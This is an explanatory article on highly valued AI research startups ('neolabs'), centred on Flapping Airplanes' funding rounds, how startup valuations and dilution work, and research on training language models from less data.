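# AI startups valued at a billion dollars before they have a product

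## What are the AI companies valued at a billion dollars before they sell anything?

A neolab is a startup that puts long-term artificial intelligence research ahead of products. Its founders usually come from a large AI company or a university. Investors fund the research, sometimes for years, hoping it will lead to a better way of building AI than the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. Since 2024, they have invested in dozens of these companies at valuations of a billion dollars or more. Many had no product or revenue at the time, and some had no plan for either.

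### The January 2026 report

Kate Clark described such companies in the Wall Street Journal article *These Billion-Dollar AI Startups Have No Products, No Revenue, and Eager Investors* (January 27, 2026). Her main example was Ben Spector, a 25-year-old on leave from a PhD at Stanford. When Spector approached venture capital firms (funds that buy shares in young companies) in the autumn of 2025, he had a lab called Flapping Airplanes and a new idea about how to train AI models, and he wanted to hire talented young researchers. He had no traditional pitch deck, no near-term plan to make money and no idea for a hit product. In January 2026 the firms invested $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By October the valuation was $6 billion (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026).

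Clark named several others. Humans&, which is building AI to help people collaborate, raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation the same month. Reflection AI had raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation in October 2025 to build an open-source model, and Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific research, had launched with $300 million in September. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had the highest valuation on her list from a completed funding round. It had raised $3 billion in all, most recently at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever said on a podcast in November 2025 that he wanted to investigate some ideas he thought were promising, but he didn't promise a breakthrough, product or revenue.

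Clark called these companies new because venture capital is paying for the research itself. "A venture-backed lab—this is a new thing," Pete Sonsini of the firm Laude Ventures told her. The most ambitious AI research used to happen in universities or inside rich corporations, such as Google, with DeepMind. Venture capital then funded startups that looked for ways to turn the results into something they could sell.

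The phenomenon is only partly new. The Journal had already reported in April 2024 that AI startups were taking in billions without a viable product, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Rake in Billions Without Having Products*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT seven years after its founding in 2015, though it spent the first few of those years as a non-profit. The biggest change after 2024 was the amount of money raised. Radical Ventures, an AI-focused venture firm, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion over those seven years, and that neolabs raised roughly seven times as much in a single recent year, which comes to about $37 billion.

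The investors in Clark's report were looking for the next OpenAI, and they could also point to a technical argument for backing small labs. Clark wrote that a large subset of leading researchers believed models such as ChatGPT and Claude had hit a dead end and would never match human intelligence, though the big AI companies disputed this. If those researchers are right, a small lab with a different idea still has a chance. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital was unpersuaded and expected the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only slightly better than what already existed, which is worth nothing in this market. Radical, which invests in such labs, also expects most of them to fall short of the frontier, but argues that one success may pay for all the failures.

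### What the word covers

The word "neolab" dates from the autumn of 2025, when Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, used it for research-focused labs that hoped to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Rise of Agent Labs* (2025), a newsletter essay, credits her with coining it but focuses on "agent labs", startups that build fast-growing products without training a leading language model of their own. Because agent labs start from existing models, they can have customers earlier than neolabs, which are trying to invent something new.

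Later definitions share a focus on research but differ on money. Radical's definition requires a focus on long-term technical breakthroughs and, typically, founders from leading industrial or academic groups, but it sets no condition on valuation or revenue. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave a stricter definition in a May 2026 post on X that AI Will (2026) shared. He defined a neolab as a "pre-revenue scale startup", usually valued above $1 billion. His phrase could include a company with a little revenue. Under the broader definition, a neolab can be quite small. Clark's report uses the word for Inception, a Stanford professor's company that had raised $50 million.

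A frontier lab, by contrast, trains the most capable models and sells access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI were once close to what neolabs are now. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova, who works on recruitment at Radical, argues that ChatGPT changed them. OpenAI had been a well-funded place to do research, but after ChatGPT it had a product to defend, which gave researchers who wanted the old arrangement a reason to leave. Likomanova compares neolabs to privately funded research institutions.

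How close these labs are to a sale varies a good deal. In May 2026 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve of them in GeekWire under the name "Virgin Unicorns", a unicorn being investors' slang for a private startup worth over a billion dollars. Nine of the twelve had no product of any kind:

- Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded ($38 billion)
- Safe Superintelligence ($32 billion)
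- Reflection AI ($8 billion)
- Ineffable Intelligence ($5.1 billion)
- Recursive Superintelligence ($4.65 billion)
- Unconventional AI ($4.5 billion)
- Humans& ($4.48 billion)
- Ricursive Intelligence ($4 billion), a different company from Recursive
- AMI Labs ($3.5 billion)

Together these nine account for about $104 billion of the list's $127 billion.

The other three companies had some work to show. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had a demonstration. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati co-founded, had Tinker, a tool that lets researchers adjust existing models. World Labs had Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes and was open to early partners. Etzioni did not count Tinker or Marble as products because neither was on general commercial sale. That is a judgement call, and a looser definition of a product would take Thinking Machines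 Lab and World Labs off the list.

Some neolabs do have revenue, but it is small relative to their valuations. Leonis Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, studied 119 neolabs in a report that appeared in Chinese as Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), "When valuation becomes a recruiting tool". Mistral, the French model developer, and Skild, a robotics company, were both valued at $14 billion. Mistral disclosed annualised revenue of about $400 million, which put its valuation at 35 times revenue. Skild disclosed $30 million, which put its valuation at about 467 times revenue. Only 16 of the 119 labs disclosed any revenue, though the other 103 may have earned some without disclosing it.

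### How a startup sells shares

A company with no revenue can be "worth" billions because all these valuations come from the prices investors agree to pay for shares. A startup sells shares to outside investors in rounds, months or years apart, and agrees a new price each time. Investors call the first sizeable sale the seed round and usually name later ones by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). In each round, the startup and investors first agree what the whole company is worth before the new money arrives, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation.

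Suppose a lab's founders and staff hold 9 million shares, and an investor agrees to put in $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $900 million. Each existing share is then worth $900 million ÷ 9 million, or $100. The lab creates 1 million new shares at that price and gives them to the investor. There are now 10 million shares, the post-money valuation is $1 billion, and the investor owns 10%. (Dividing by the pre-money figure, which gives 11.1%, is a common slip.)

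Investors have paid the lab $100 million for new shares. The other $900 million of its valuation is inferred by multiplying the price of one new share by the 9 million existing shares, which nobody sold, and no one has offered a billion dollars for the whole lab.

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares. A founder with 6 million of the original 9 million shares owned two thirds of the lab before the first round and owns 60% after it, but at $100 each those shares are worth $600 million both before and after. Suppose the lab sells another 2.5 million shares a year later at $400 each, raising $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. The founder's stake falls to 48% and the first investor's from 10% to 8%, but that 8% is worth $400 million, four times what the investor paid. This can happen even if the lab hasn't sold any products. If the second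 round had been priced below $100 a share, both would have lost paper value as well as percentage, which is the danger for a lab that has to keep raising money.

A billion-dollar valuation applies the price investors paid for preferred stock to every share, including the common stock that founders and employees normally hold. Preferred stock carries extra rights, and the most important one here is the right to take the investors' money out first if another company buys the lab. If a larger company bought the toy lab for $150 million after its first round, the investor could, on the usual terms, either reclaim its $100 million or convert to common stock and take 10% of the price, $15 million. It would reclaim the $100 million, leaving $50 million for the 9 million common shares, or about $5.56 each, compared with the $100 implied by the round. If all shares had equal rights, each would fetch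 $15. The protection stops mattering once the sale price passes $1 billion, because 10% is then worth more than $100 million.

Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of the former DeepMind scientist David Silver, at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes article. That made the post-money valuation $5.1 billion and gave the investors about 21.6% of the company. Ineffable had sold a much smaller batch of shares about a month earlier, at a far lower price. News reports often omit whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. Clark's report gives Reflection AI's round as $2 billion at $8 billion. The investors bought 25% of Reflection if $8 billion is the post-money valuation, or 20% if it is pre-money.

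A valuation also requires a completed sale of shares. Clark reported that Thinking Machines was in talks in late 2025 to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. According to the Leonis study, that round did not close, so the company's last actual valuation was $12 billion, set when it raised $2 billion earlier that year.

Neolabs rely on the same kind of venture funding that software startups have used for decades, but they raise more money and their investors wait longer for results. In the 2010s, by Leonis's account, a software company could spend a few million dollars to find out whether anyone wanted its product, and it had usage and sales figures within months. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the venture firm NEA, says a neolab raises $50 million to $500 million before it has revenue, and that its investors should expect to hold their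 shares for five to seven years before any commercial signal.

### How many there are

Clark wrote that researchers and investors generally put the number of neolabs "in the dozens", compared with more than a thousand startups worth at least a billion dollars. Others have tried to count the neolabs properly, but their results seem impossible to reconcile.

| Who counted | When | Labs | Money raised | Combined valuation |
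|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, Wall Street Journal | January 2026 | "dozens" | not given | not given |
| Etzioni, in GeekWire | May 2026 | 12 | about $30 billion | about $127 billion |
| Das, Menlo Ventures, via AI Will | May 2026 | 63 | not given | not given |
| Joshi and colleagues, NEA | June 2026 | 86 | not given | $1.68 trillion |
| Radical Ventures | 2026 | over 40 | over $40 billion | not given |
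| Leonis Capital, via Sina Tech | by September 2026 | 119 | $94.3 billion | not given |

The last two columns measure different things, which causes some of the confusion. Money raised is cash that investors have paid or committed. Combined valuation is each company's number of shares times its latest share price, as in the toy example, added up across the companies. For Etzioni's twelve, it is more than four times the money raised.

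NEA's $1.68 trillion is the largest number in the table and the least informative about neolabs, because it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. NEA's list of 86 also includes DeepMind, which is a division of Alphabet, not a startup. NEA attributes 93.6% of the total to general-purpose frontier developers, and counts Safe Superintelligence as one of them. The specialised labs on the list together account for the remainder, about $108 billion.

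Etzioni's list of twelve has the opposite problem, because it leaves out companies that qualify. Flapping Airplanes met his test in January but isn't included. The lowest valuation on the list is $3.5 billion, so it is a top twelve rather than a full count. Project Prometheus also accounts for most of the money raised, with $16.2 billion, more than the other eleven combined. The median lab had raised a little over $1 billion at a valuation of around $5 billion, which represents these companies better than the average does.

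Radical and Leonis both add up money raised since 2024 (Kotite and Rosenberg's *The Rise of NeoLabs* gives that starting date for Radical's figure), yet Leonis's total is more than twice as large. The two firms seem to roughly agree on what a typical lab has raised, with averages of about $1 billion for Radical and $0.8 billion for Leonis, but Leonis counts more labs. Its 119 include Chinese companies, makers of humanoid robots, drug-discovery labs and developers like Mistral that already have substantial sales. Timing probably matters too, since Radical found that funding was doubling every two quarters, and a count taken half a year later would be much larger for that reason alone. Radical's own total falls to just $15 billion when it includes only labs pursuing general intelligence, rather than a speciality such as biology or audio.

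The term "neolab" has quickly come to cover more companies. In November 2025, The Information's *‘Neolabs’ Rivaling OpenAI, New Finishing School for Founders, Circle’s Q3 Earnings* (2025) described neolabs as a group that had raised $2.5 billion. Reflection and Thinking Machines had by then raised $4 billion between them, so that figure must have left out at least one of the two, though every later list includes or would include both.

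As of spring 2026, Etzioni's twelve is a safe minimum for the number of companies worth a billion dollars with nothing on general sale. Das's 63 is a reasonable guess at the maximum, because Das's definition includes labs with some revenue and a few valued below a billion dollars. Leonis's 119 is a broader figure, about how much money has gone into AI research companies of every sort.

Most of the people who count these startups also invest in them or work for firms that do. Radical's holdings include World Labs, Periodic Labs and Ricursive Intelligence. In December 2026 it led a $1.2 billion seed round for Discovery Loop, the new company of former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. NEA has backed World Labs, Sakana AI and CuspAI. Das's employer, Menlo Ventures, invested in Flapping Airplanes and, in November 2026, in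 Noeri, a Stanford professors' lab (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Leonis, a smaller investor, raised a $25 million fund in 2025 to look for the next OpenAI, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). Its backers include researchers and executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two earlier holdings that the article named, MaintainX and Motion, are not research labs.

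These interests matter more for which companies the sources include and what they conclude than for the individual funding figures, many of which companies announce and reporters check. The clearest example is NEA's essay, in which the firm argues that because value is concentrated in a few giants, the next good returns will come from specialised labs, the kind of company NEA has been investing in. Both the essay and Radical's report end by inviting neolab founders to get in touch.

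## How did Flapping Airplanes raise money at $1.5 billion and then at $6 billion?

Flapping Airplanes is a San Francisco lab that Ben Spector, his brother Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025. They want to build AI that learns from far less data than current models need, as people and animals do. The name refers to what AI might borrow from nature. Most public information about the company comes from its founders and investors.

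### The founders

Ben Spector studied at MIT and then began a PhD at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré. Investors knew him mainly for Prod, a student-run incubator (a programme that helps people start companies) he co-founded and led. GV, Alphabet's venture capital firm, explained its investment in an essay called *Better Wings*, which credits Prod with companies worth more than $50 billion combined, including the coding tool Cursor and the chip designer Etched. That figure is the full value of companies that other people founded and ran. Index Ventures, another backer, claims less in its essay *Taking Flight*, which says Ben "played a meaningful role" in forming and shaping the companies early on.

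Asher Spector, a former North American debating champion, is a year older and had just finished a PhD in statistics at Stanford. Smith was 21 in January 2026. He had worked for three years at Neuralink, the brain-implant company, while studying at Georgia Tech, and held a Thiel Fellowship, which pays students to drop out and pursue their own projects.

The backers' accounts don't mention any of the three founders having worked at a frontier lab. That makes them unusual among founders of the most highly valued neolabs, such as Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and David Silver, who had all held senior positions at OpenAI or DeepMind.

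### A pitch to people who already knew them

Ben Spector took leave from Stanford in September 2025 and pitched investors that autumn without a product plan or a conventional deck. Some of them had made up their minds about the brothers well before then.

Index Ventures gives the fullest account. One of its investors, Mark, had known Asher since they were students at Harvard, and knew Ben through Prod. Mark's colleague Shardul met Ben by chance in Ré's office, went for a two-hour walk with him and then phoned Mark to say "Ben Spector is a sensation." Index was already keen to invest when Asher later mentioned that the brothers were thinking of starting a company, and the firm writes that with some entrepreneurs "it doesn't matter what they're building."

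David Cahn, the partner behind Sequoia Capital's investment, says almost the same in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, where he describes meeting the kind of founder "you want to back" whatever the project. A product plan would have made little difference to investors who thought this way, which helps explain how the founders raised money without one.

The exact timing is less clear. Sequoia dates its partnership with the company to 2025, while Menlo Ventures' *Flapping Airplanes* page gives 2026 and calls the investment a seed round. GV refers to the company's "initial funding rounds". The company may therefore have received the $180 million it announced in January in stages, and the earliest investors may have paid less per share than the last ones.

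### The January round

The founders announced the money on January 28, 2026, when the lab was two months old. Index says it led the round with GV and Sequoia, but GV names only itself and Sequoia as leaders and lists Index and Menlo as participants. IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes* also lists XTX Ventures, Fundomo, Nova Global, Conviction and Victor Lazarte. Jeff Dean, then chief scientist at Google DeepMind, invested his own money. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, became an adviser.

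The company had 11 employees, including the founders, so it had raised about $16 million and was valued at about $136 million per employee. It planned to spend most of the money on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a written summary of an interview that Smith and Asher Spector gave to the technology show TBPN.

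### Hiring newcomers

Flapping Airplanes looks for people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a quant firm (a trading company that relies on mathematics), and mostly avoids competing for famous researchers. One of the first 11 employees was an 18-year-old high-school student. GV says the recruits include "high-school prodigies" and "math olympians".

Cost is one reason for this policy. Clark reported that the heads of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire individual AI experts, more than Flapping Airplanes raised in its January round. Well-funded labs can also struggle to keep their stars. Thinking Machines lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Dave Munichiello, a managing partner at GV, told Clark that investors now wonder whether founders are in it for ten years or "have four houses that they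 need to pay" for.

The backers also argue that young people do better research. Cahn told Clark that the best science has come from people in their mid-twenties, citing Albert Einstein, who was 26 in his "miracle year" of 1905. GV likes that the recruits have not yet absorbed what it calls the "dogma of scale", the belief that more data and compute are all AI needs.

The argument about cost is stronger than the argument about youth. Einstein is a single example, which is little evidence of how often young teams succeed. Smith told TBPN that the lab hires experienced people too, and Index describes a team that pairs established researchers with younger ones. People who were unknown when the lab hired them could still leave, because if the research goes well, they will become the kind of researchers that larger companies try to poach.

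Universities may also lose researchers. Stefano Ermon, the Stanford professor who founded the neolab Inception, told Clark he was seeing more turnover in academia than at any time in his decade of teaching, and worried that it might become harder to train the next generation. Cahn shares some of this concern and fears that moving would-be PhD students into work on ever-larger models could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. He presents Flapping Airplanes as a remedy because it offers the independence of a PhD with better pay. But it recruits from the same pool, so universities still lose these people.

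### What the backers say they bought

Sequoia, GV and Index own shares in Flapping Airplanes, so they gain if other investors and potential recruits think well of it. Cahn's essay ends with the company's recruiting address, and GV's ends with an invitation for researchers to join.

Besides praising the founders, the three firms make a technical argument. Cahn writes that AI developers have run out of internet text to train on, and that data now limits progress more than compute does. People learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models use, and Index takes this as a sign that better ways of learning have yet to be found.

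Cahn connects this to how long investors should wait. He argues that a company that puts scale first will prefer projects that pay off in one or two years, while one that puts research first can take on projects that need five to ten years and should make many bets that each have a low chance of working. He concedes that the approaches overlap, since new research also needs chips and good research makes those chips more productive.

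Several of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms joined the round, and Humans& raised more than twice as much in the same month, so it is hard to see the investment as the "anti-consensus bet" GV calls it. GV itself points out that some of the firms that backed the existing AI labs are also backing this one. By January 2026 plenty of investors were willing to pay for the research idea, even if it was perhaps unpopular inside the large labs.

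None of the three essays contains a revenue forecast, a planned product or an experimental result. They help explain why the firms invested, including how much the founders' personal qualities mattered to them, but offer very little evidence that the research will succeed.

### Why the founders put off revenue

Smith told TBPN that customers would distract the team from its main problem. Revenue makes a company focus on delivering what its customers want, and he preferred to spend that effort on basic research. The lab was not working with any business customers in January, although the founders had commercial backgrounds.

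They did think customers existed. Asher Spector described companies that have little data of their own, whose AI suppliers ask for more and whose in-house teams are disappointed with the results. He saw demand in robotics, scientific discovery and financial trading, where data can be scarce. Smith said that if the lab made learning a million times more data-efficient, adapting AI to a particular industry would become a million times easier. The lab had not reported any such improvement.

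Smith also admitted he knew little about the eventual product. He said a model that learns from less data might not be smaller or cheaper to run. He suspected it could even be larger, because he estimated that the human brain does more computation per word than today's models do.

There is a reasonable case for putting off sales. A team of 11 can easily spend all its time on a few demanding customers, and with $180 million, the lab didn't need their money yet. But sales are one of the few signs of progress that outsiders can check, so a lab without them has to show progress another way, such as by publishing results.

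### The October round

On October 21, 2026, nine months after the first announcement, the company said it had raised $1 billion in a Series A round led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. Sequoia, GV and Kleiner Perkins also took part. Bloomberg reported the $6 billion valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, is also an investor, though Stanciuc does not say when it bought its shares.

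Index, Sequoia and GV were therefore buying for a second time. Existing investors have mixed incentives when they help set a new price, because a high price raises the paper value of the shares they already own but makes the new shares more expensive. Lux does not appear on the published lists of January investors, so its co-leading the round is better evidence that an outsider found the price acceptable.

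By then the company had "a couple dozen staff", according to the headline of Rojas (2026). If that means about 24 people, the valuation had risen to roughly $250 million per employee.

### How much of the company investors bought

Neither Clark nor Stanciuc says whether the valuations are pre-money or post-money. Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) calls the October figure post-money, but it is a single, fairly obscure source, so the table gives both readings.

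| If both valuations are | Share sold in January | Share sold in October | Total share sold, after October's dilution | Rise in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | 12.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 3.3 times |
| Pre-money | 10.7% | 14.3% | 23.5% | 3.6 times |

If the valuations include the money raised (post-money), the January investors bought 12% of a $1.5 billion company for $180 million, and the October round sold 16.7% of a $6 billion company for $1 billion. The October round diluted the January stake to 10%, so the two rounds together account for 26.7% of the company. If the valuations exclude the money raised (pre-money), the company was worth $1.68 billion after the January round and $7 billion after the October round, so the investors bought 10.7% in January and 14.3% in October.

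Either way, investors paid $1.18 billion for about a quarter of the company, and the founders, staff and any other shareholders kept the rest.

As the last column shows, the January investors gained less than the usual description of the valuation as having "quadrupled" suggests. If both figures are post-money, the $6 billion includes $1 billion of new cash, so investors valued the existing company at $5 billion, compared with $1.5 billion in January. Each January share therefore rose to about 3.3 times its original price, and the original $180 million stake was worth $600 million on paper. The share price would have quadrupled only if the January figure was post-money and the October one pre-money.

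These calculations assume that everyone in the January round paid the same price and that the company created no other shares between the rounds. If Sequoia or others bought some of their shares more cheaply in 2025, investors own more of the company than the table shows. Startups also often create shares for new employees, which would make the rise in the share price smaller.

### What changed between the rounds

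In January the founders and their backers talked mainly about data. Cahn had written that data, not compute, was the bottleneck. By October Asher Spector expected demand for AI to grow faster than the supply of both chips and data, according to remarks to Bloomberg that Stanciuc relayed. The lab was still working on training models with less data, but it now also wanted to get more work out of each chip.

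Spector said that 10% more performance per chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". With that improvement, a company that spends $1 billion a year on chips could do the same amount of computing with about 9% fewer of them and save roughly $90 million. Several AI companies spend many times $1 billion, so they could save much more, if Flapping Airplanes can deliver the improvement and persuade them to pay for it.

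Smith said the lab had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. EconoTimes describes software that coordinates work across many GPUs. The founders say one program can handle training, inference (running a finished model) and other kinds of computing.

The founders had also become clearer about how they would make money. In January Smith could not say whether the lab's models would be cheaper to run. In October Asher Spector said the company planned to eventually sell its technology so that other companies could use AI more cheaply. He gave no date, and the lab still had nothing for sale.

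Chip software would probably bring in revenue sooner than a new way of learning. Engineers can measure whether a program runs faster, and a buyer can see the saving on its next bill. But chip software is a more crowded field, and a faster program would not show that the lab's original idea about data was right.

### What the lab has published

The founders told TBPN in January that they would build in public and release some of their research soon. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a paper, code release or measured result in the company's name. The October investors may have seen private results that justified a higher price, but outsiders cannot check this.

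The closest thing to a public technical record seems to be older work on GPU software. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026), a paper by other researchers, credits "Spector et al." with a hand-built "megakernel" for Llama-1B, a small language model from Meta. The citation gives only a surname, but it probably refers to Ben Spector. A GPU normally runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and parts of the chip sit idle while each one starts. A megakernel combines the kernels into one program, which removes those idle periods.

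This supports the idea that the company knows how to get more computation out of chips, though others are pursuing the same goal. *AutoMegaKernel* automatically generates megakernels for a family of Llama-style models, although its individual kernels are not as good as hand-built ones. MPK, another automated system, has cut models' response times by a factor of up to 1.7.

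## What research are these companies paid to do?

Most neolabs claim that making today's language models larger will not be enough to reach AGI. Oren Etzioni found some version of this claim at all twelve companies he listed in GeekWire. The companies disagree about what else is needed, and each has raised money to pursue its own answer.

The claim concerns one way of building AI, in which developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. After this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on exercises that a program or a person can score. Scaling means doing this with more parameters,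 data and compute.

### Has scaling reached a dead end?

The neolabs' best-known slogan comes from Ilya Sutskever, who said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that the field was going back to the age of research, only with big computers. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He argued that text for pretraining is finite and that models generalise much worse than people do. Cahn, the Sequoia investor, describes a "research paradigm" in which AGI is two or three breakthroughs away.

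Researchers at the frontier labs disagreed. That same month, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, wrote that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen, and that he saw no sign of a limit to further progress.

The results of 2026 support Vinyals, at least on capability. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% on the same test for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable could use tools, which may explain part of the rise, but a type of model that had hit a ceiling in early 2025 could not have improved this much.

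The exam is much weaker evidence about how efficiently models learn. A score measures what a model can do after training, and two models can get the same score even if one was trained on a thousand times more text. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that most recent progress has come from more and better data. He says that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and marking schemes, and that a model may then attempt a single exercise hundreds or thousands of times. Companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

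A neolab can therefore be right that current models learn inefficiently even if it is wrong about the dead end. But the inefficiency may not matter commercially. Patel himself points out that a developer can afford to train a model very wastefully because it spreads the cost over billions of uses.

### Learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes wants to reduce the amount of data models need. The amounts in the table come from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), Patel, and the LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

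| Learner | Language taken in |
|---|---|
| Child, up to age 12 | 24 to 84 million words |
| Person, up to adulthood | about 200 million tokens |
| Llama 3.1, a Meta model | 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3, an Alibaba model | 36 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model | 40 trillion tokens |

Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is roughly 130,000 times as many words as a child at the top of the range has heard by age 12. The ratio for Llama 4 Scout is about 360,000.

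#### Is the comparison fair?

The LessWrong essay argues that most of this gap is only apparent. A child also sees, hears and touches things, and mostly learns what a dog is before learning the word. The essay estimates that the eyes alone send a child's brain about 300 terabytes of information by age 12, around 15 times as much as the largest open text collections contain. People also bring earlier knowledge to anything new. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that they were no longer recognizable, players took more than 20 minutes.

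Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, both point out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. That is hard to explain if visual data accounts for most of the difference. Patel also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the parameters of a frontier model take terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning, which is what Flapping Airplanes is looking for.

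The essay's other explanation is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), perhaps 15 times as many as the largest current models have parameters. But there is a limit to how much size can help. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to the results of many training runs:

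L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and E are constants. If a developer splits a compute budget between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34 = 0.82 times the data term, so the two sum to 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it could have a data term 1.82 times as large and reach the same loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

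Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula describes only training in which the model reads fresh text once, so a better method could have a different limit. But it still rules out the easiest answer, which is to build a bigger model and change nothing else.

#### Why repeating data stops helping

A developer that runs short of text can train a model on the same text again. On the first pass all the text is new, so the model can predict it well only by learning general patterns. On later passes it can also improve its predictions by memorising particular passages, which doesn't help with new text. Its loss keeps falling on the training text but levels off and then rises on other text, which is called overfitting.

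Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how useful repeated text is for training. They trained models for several passes over a fixed text, then worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss in a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so training on a text twice was nearly as good as training once on twice as much text.

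The value of repeated tokens then falls. When a model with a billion parameters made four passes over a billion tokens, the average repeated token was worth 0.59 of a fresh one, so the 3 billion tokens in the extra passes were worth about 1.8 billion fresh tokens. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass had worse results than the single pass.

The damage from training repeatedly on the same text grows roughly in proportion to the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the amount of unique text. This is a problem for anyone who wants a very large model to learn from little text, as the brain seems to. On the same text, the best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

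#### Training with unlimited compute

In the best-known attempt to do better, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. By coincidence, 200 million tokens is also Patel's estimate for a person's whole childhood.

They began with the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly pushes it back up. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with that change, bigger models were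 consistently better.

Next they trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Each model seems to learn slightly different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving over the usual approach |
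|---|---|---|
| Usual approach, best result | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, projected limit | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Weight decay and ensembling, projected limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The often-quoted saving of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a saving of 3.75 times, and their best single model achieved 2.09 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so they trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

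They reported a larger saving, of 17.5 times, when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion. The comparison favours the ensemble, because it combines eight models and the single model used older training settings. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone (a batch is the text a model processes between adjustments) raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

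Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches also helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters learn from repeated text, so that it kept improving for 20 passes instead of 8. When Min also cut the documents into new sequences for every pass and changed how the model stored its vocabulary, the model kept improving for 32 passes. But training with small batches is slow, because the adjustments have to happen one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to reach its best result.

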